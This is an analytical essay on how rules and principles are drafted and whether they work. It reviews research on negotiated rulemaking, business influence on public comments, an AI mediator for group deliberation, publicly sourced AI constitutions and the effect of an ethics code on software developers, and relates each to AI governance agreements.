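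An American agency normally drafts a rule itself, publishes the draft for public comment, and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first convenes a committee of companies, citizen groups and its own staff, who try to agree on the draft. Every member must consent unless all of them accept a looser standard for agreement. Supporters expected the procedure to save time and prevent lawsuits.

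Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both claims. Federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings by the end of 1996, and 35 had produced a final rule. His main comparison used the 12 of those rules issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency.

Those 12 rules took an average of 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 days for the more substantial EPA rules in an earlier study. The 95-day difference is probably an artefact of when each study started counting. Coglianese started when the EPA announced a committee, while the earlier study started when a project entered the agency's internal files. For the four negotiated rules in both studies, his method gave an average 131 days shorter. Participants also spent six times as much professional staff time on a negotiated rule as on an ordinary one, according to preliminary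 figures he cites.

A government review had claimed that negotiation cut the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80 per cent to 20. Coglianese found no analysis behind the 80 per cent figure, and his search of court records contradicted both numbers.

| EPA rules | Number of rules | Share that someone challenged in court |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 1,568 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major laws, 1980–1991 | 220 | 35% |
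| Negotiated rules completed by the end of 1996 | 12 | 50% |

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, but they are fairly strong evidence against the advertised challenge rate of 20 per cent. If each negotiated rule had the ordinary 35 per cent chance of a challenge, six or more of the 12 would still end up in court about one time in five. If the true rate were 20 per cent, that would happen only about one time in fifty.

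The main objection to any such comparison is that agencies chose which rules to negotiate. If they had picked the most contentious ones, negotiation would look worse than it was. Coglianese argued that the selection instead made negotiation look better than it was, because official guidance told agencies to choose rules that affected few parties and did not require anyone to compromise a fundamental value. The EPA never negotiated its broadest rules, such as its national air quality standards.

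He also explained how negotiation can create disputes. Some come from the choice of members. When furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups negotiated a rule on wood coatings, they agreed to list other chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee then went to court over the list. Parties also disagree about what their agreement meant, including whether silence on a subject ruled out later action. And a company that made concessions to win a clause resents losing it more than another company resents never having had it. An asbestos industry group even challenged a rule for schools after signing a limited statement of agreement on it.

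#### Harter's reply

Philip Harter called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He had a stake in the matter. The Federalist Society's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes him as the widely recognised principal architect of the Negotiated Rulemaking Act. He argued that events outside the negotiations caused some of the delay. For example, the EPA folded an agreed rule on chemical leaks into a much larger one after Congress changed the law. In 2000 he added that Coglianese had measured several negotiations wrongly and had not separated different kinds of legal challenge.

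The last point is reasonable in principle, since an oil company that sued over the individual baseline the EPA had assigned it in a gasoline rule, and got the EPA to agree to adjust it, had hardly rejected the whole bargain. But people file small complaints against ordinary rules too, so it would be unfair to leave them out for only one group. On the leaks rule, Coglianese counted the time only up to the committee's last announced meeting, and the EPA's major negotiated air rules still took longer on average than the major air rules in the earlier study. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), he wrote that Harter had no credible evidence for the newer claim that negotiation produces better rules.

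Coglianese's argument is stronger, but there were too few rules to settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* still treats the effects on speed and litigation as open to question.

#### What applies to AI agreements

Harter's original design had safeguards that most AI negotiations lack. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) lists an impartial mediator, the consent of all participants, and an agency negotiator who could tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. The EU code had something like the third safeguard, because the Commission could impose common rules. The White House accord had neither a neutral drafter nor an agency ready to write a stricter version.

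The White House accord is probably open to the same disputes about membership and meaning. Small developers outside it are in much the same position as the chemical associations, and the signatories can argue over whether its silence about release dates means that an audit can never delay a release. Coglianese's measure of success, however, doesn't suit the accord. Companies sue over a federal rule because it binds them, but a company that dislikes the accord can interpret it generously or ignore it, so an absence of lawsuits would not be evidence that the signatories agree.

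### Whose comments change a rule

Most people outside a negotiation can only send comments on a draft. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 to test whether business comments had more effect than others. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found this bias.

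The study shows an association, which may have innocent explanations. A company may persuade an agency because it knows what a machine costs, or may ask for a change that officials already intended to make. The rules drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so most were probably obscure. This matters because political attention seems to limit what interest groups can achieve. A companion study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence but attention from the president did not.

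Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, later found a similar result in a much larger sample of more than 1,500 regulations that agencies had sent to the White House budget office for review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. They theorised that lobbying works best when different groups agree. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Maraam Dwidar similarly said that agencies respond more to written comments from coalitions of diverse organisations. Both results are associations, and lobbyists may concentrate on rules they expect to be able to change.

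This research makes the campaigners' suspicion about the EU code more plausible but does not prove it. A bias towards business would produce changes like those to the discrimination and copyright provisions. The partial retreat after members of the European Parliament complained also fits the finding about legislators' attention.

The American studies may understate companies' influence on voluntary AI texts, because companies can refuse to sign those but must obey a federal rule. But "business" is a poor category for disputes such as the one over copyright, in which publishers and AI developers are both businesses and want opposite things. For civil society groups, Dwidar's work suggests that a joint comment from publishers, writers and consumer groups may achieve more than three separate submissions.

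### A language model as the drafter

Commenters react to wording that somebody else has chosen. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a language model to write the wording from people's own opinions. The system is often called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and its procedure closely resembles the single negotiating text:

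1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. The model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The members see the leading statements, rank them and criticise the winner.
4. The model revises the statement in response, and the members rank the new versions.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, and The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* notes that the research took place in the UK. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found that sharing opinions without a mediator did not reduce division, so the reduction probably came from the drafting and revising.

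A 56 per cent preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so an experienced diplomat might have done better. It is also unclear what the ratings measure, because people can like a statement for being fair or for being vague, and the participants never had to apply theirs to a hard case.

Later writing has added more debate than data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* noted that relatively little empirical work had examined how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepted the findings as statistically sound but argued that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. This matters in diplomacy because delegates who have worked out a compromise in person may trust each other more at the next meeting.

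A model could still help with some of the work in AI negotiations. The chairs of the EU code were short of time, and a model could have drafted trial wording for each disputed clause and shown participants how it had handled their objections. The chairs could then have accepted or rejected the wording.

The reduction in division is less likely to carry over to negotiations over AI principles. The participants could change their minds freely and lost nothing by agreeing, but a government delegate has instructions from home, and a company's lawyer knows what a delayed release would cost. Neither will drop an objection just because a paragraph is well written. Choosing a mediator would also be awkward, because Google DeepMind researchers built the one in this study, and Google is a party to nearly every agreement a mediator of this kind might help to draft.

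### A thousand Americans write principles for a chatbot

The participants' statements in the British experiment had no further use, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, trained a model on what the public had written. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of using principles supplied by about 1,000 Americans.

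Participants used an online platform to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers selected statements according to the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand to make a constitution. They trained one model on this constitution and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the participants' constitution showed less social bias.

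The rewriting is a weak point because four team members from the two organisations did it together, which gave them much the same power as the drafter of a single negotiating text. The team also evaluated the models it had trained. However, Anthropic published the public's constitution with a comparison to its own, so outsiders can check the wording, which they can't do for the principles that failed the Asilomar survey.

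Two later papers raise different doubts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) regards the public model's equal or better performance as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because a minority that objects to a popular principle still gets a model trained on it. *C3AI* (2025) points out that a good overall score does not show that a model follows any particular principle, and that nobody had yet investigated whether models do. In its tests, models followed prohibitions fairly well but struggled with positively worded principles, the kind that people tended to prefer. If this holds for other models, a model trained on the public's preferred wording could fail to follow it.

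In the experiment, ordinary people's principles worked about as well as the company's, at least for guiding a chatbot's conduct. This weakens one excuse for leaving the public out, which is that their principles would be unworkable.

Public consultation offers much less help with agreements between developers. A participant who votes for an honest chatbot gives up nothing if the vote succeeds, but a company that accepts a low threshold for dangerous capabilities may have to withdraw a product while its competitor keeps selling one. Citizens can therefore agree on a rule that the companies would never accept from one another. Their agreement could still put pressure on a company, particularly if the organisers asked about the company's own duties, such as when it should let outsiders test a model. The participants in 2023 were writing rules for the chatbot, and Anthropic remained free to decide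 what to do with their answers.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A company can train a model directly on a written principle but must rely on its employees to remember it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics changed what software developers said they would do. Mittelstadt cited the study as evidence that principles alone achieve little.

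The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine starting a job as a lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on "strong ethical standards", while the rest learned that it was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and saw a short version of it. Everyone then considered 11 scenarios, on subjects such as collecting users' data and reporting problems, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

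The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut pollution only during official tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

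That example is discouraging, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in other scenarios. With about 50 professionals in each group, a test of one scenario would miss a real fall from 50 to 30 per cent roughly four times in ten, and more often after the usual correction for running many tests. McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might give significant results. The comparison was also demanding. The control group had heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. In other fields, several experiments have found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others have found no effect.

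The study also had a hopeful result among the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories. None of them would have written the cheating software, while about a quarter of the other students would have. NC State (2018), the researchers' university, quoted Emerson Murphy-Hill asking what the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour if a code did not, and vivid cases may be part of the answer. But the study did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result rests on a small group of students.

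AI companies now have their own cautionary tale, the break-in at Hugging Face. An engineer who remembers it may take a warning from a test more seriously than one who has only read that models should be safe. This is a guess, because the study measured only what people intended to do in an imaginary job.

The negative result applies best to documents like the Asilomar principles, which an employee can read and agree with without learning what to do at work. It applies less well to safety frameworks and the EU code, which assign tasks to named roles and, in the EU, are backed by a regulator. The developers in the experiment did not answer to a manager or face penalties. An AI company could run a closer test at little cost. It could give some staff a bare principle about dangerous models, give others the same principle with a trigger, a deadline and a named person to notify, and then show both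 groups the same worrying test result.
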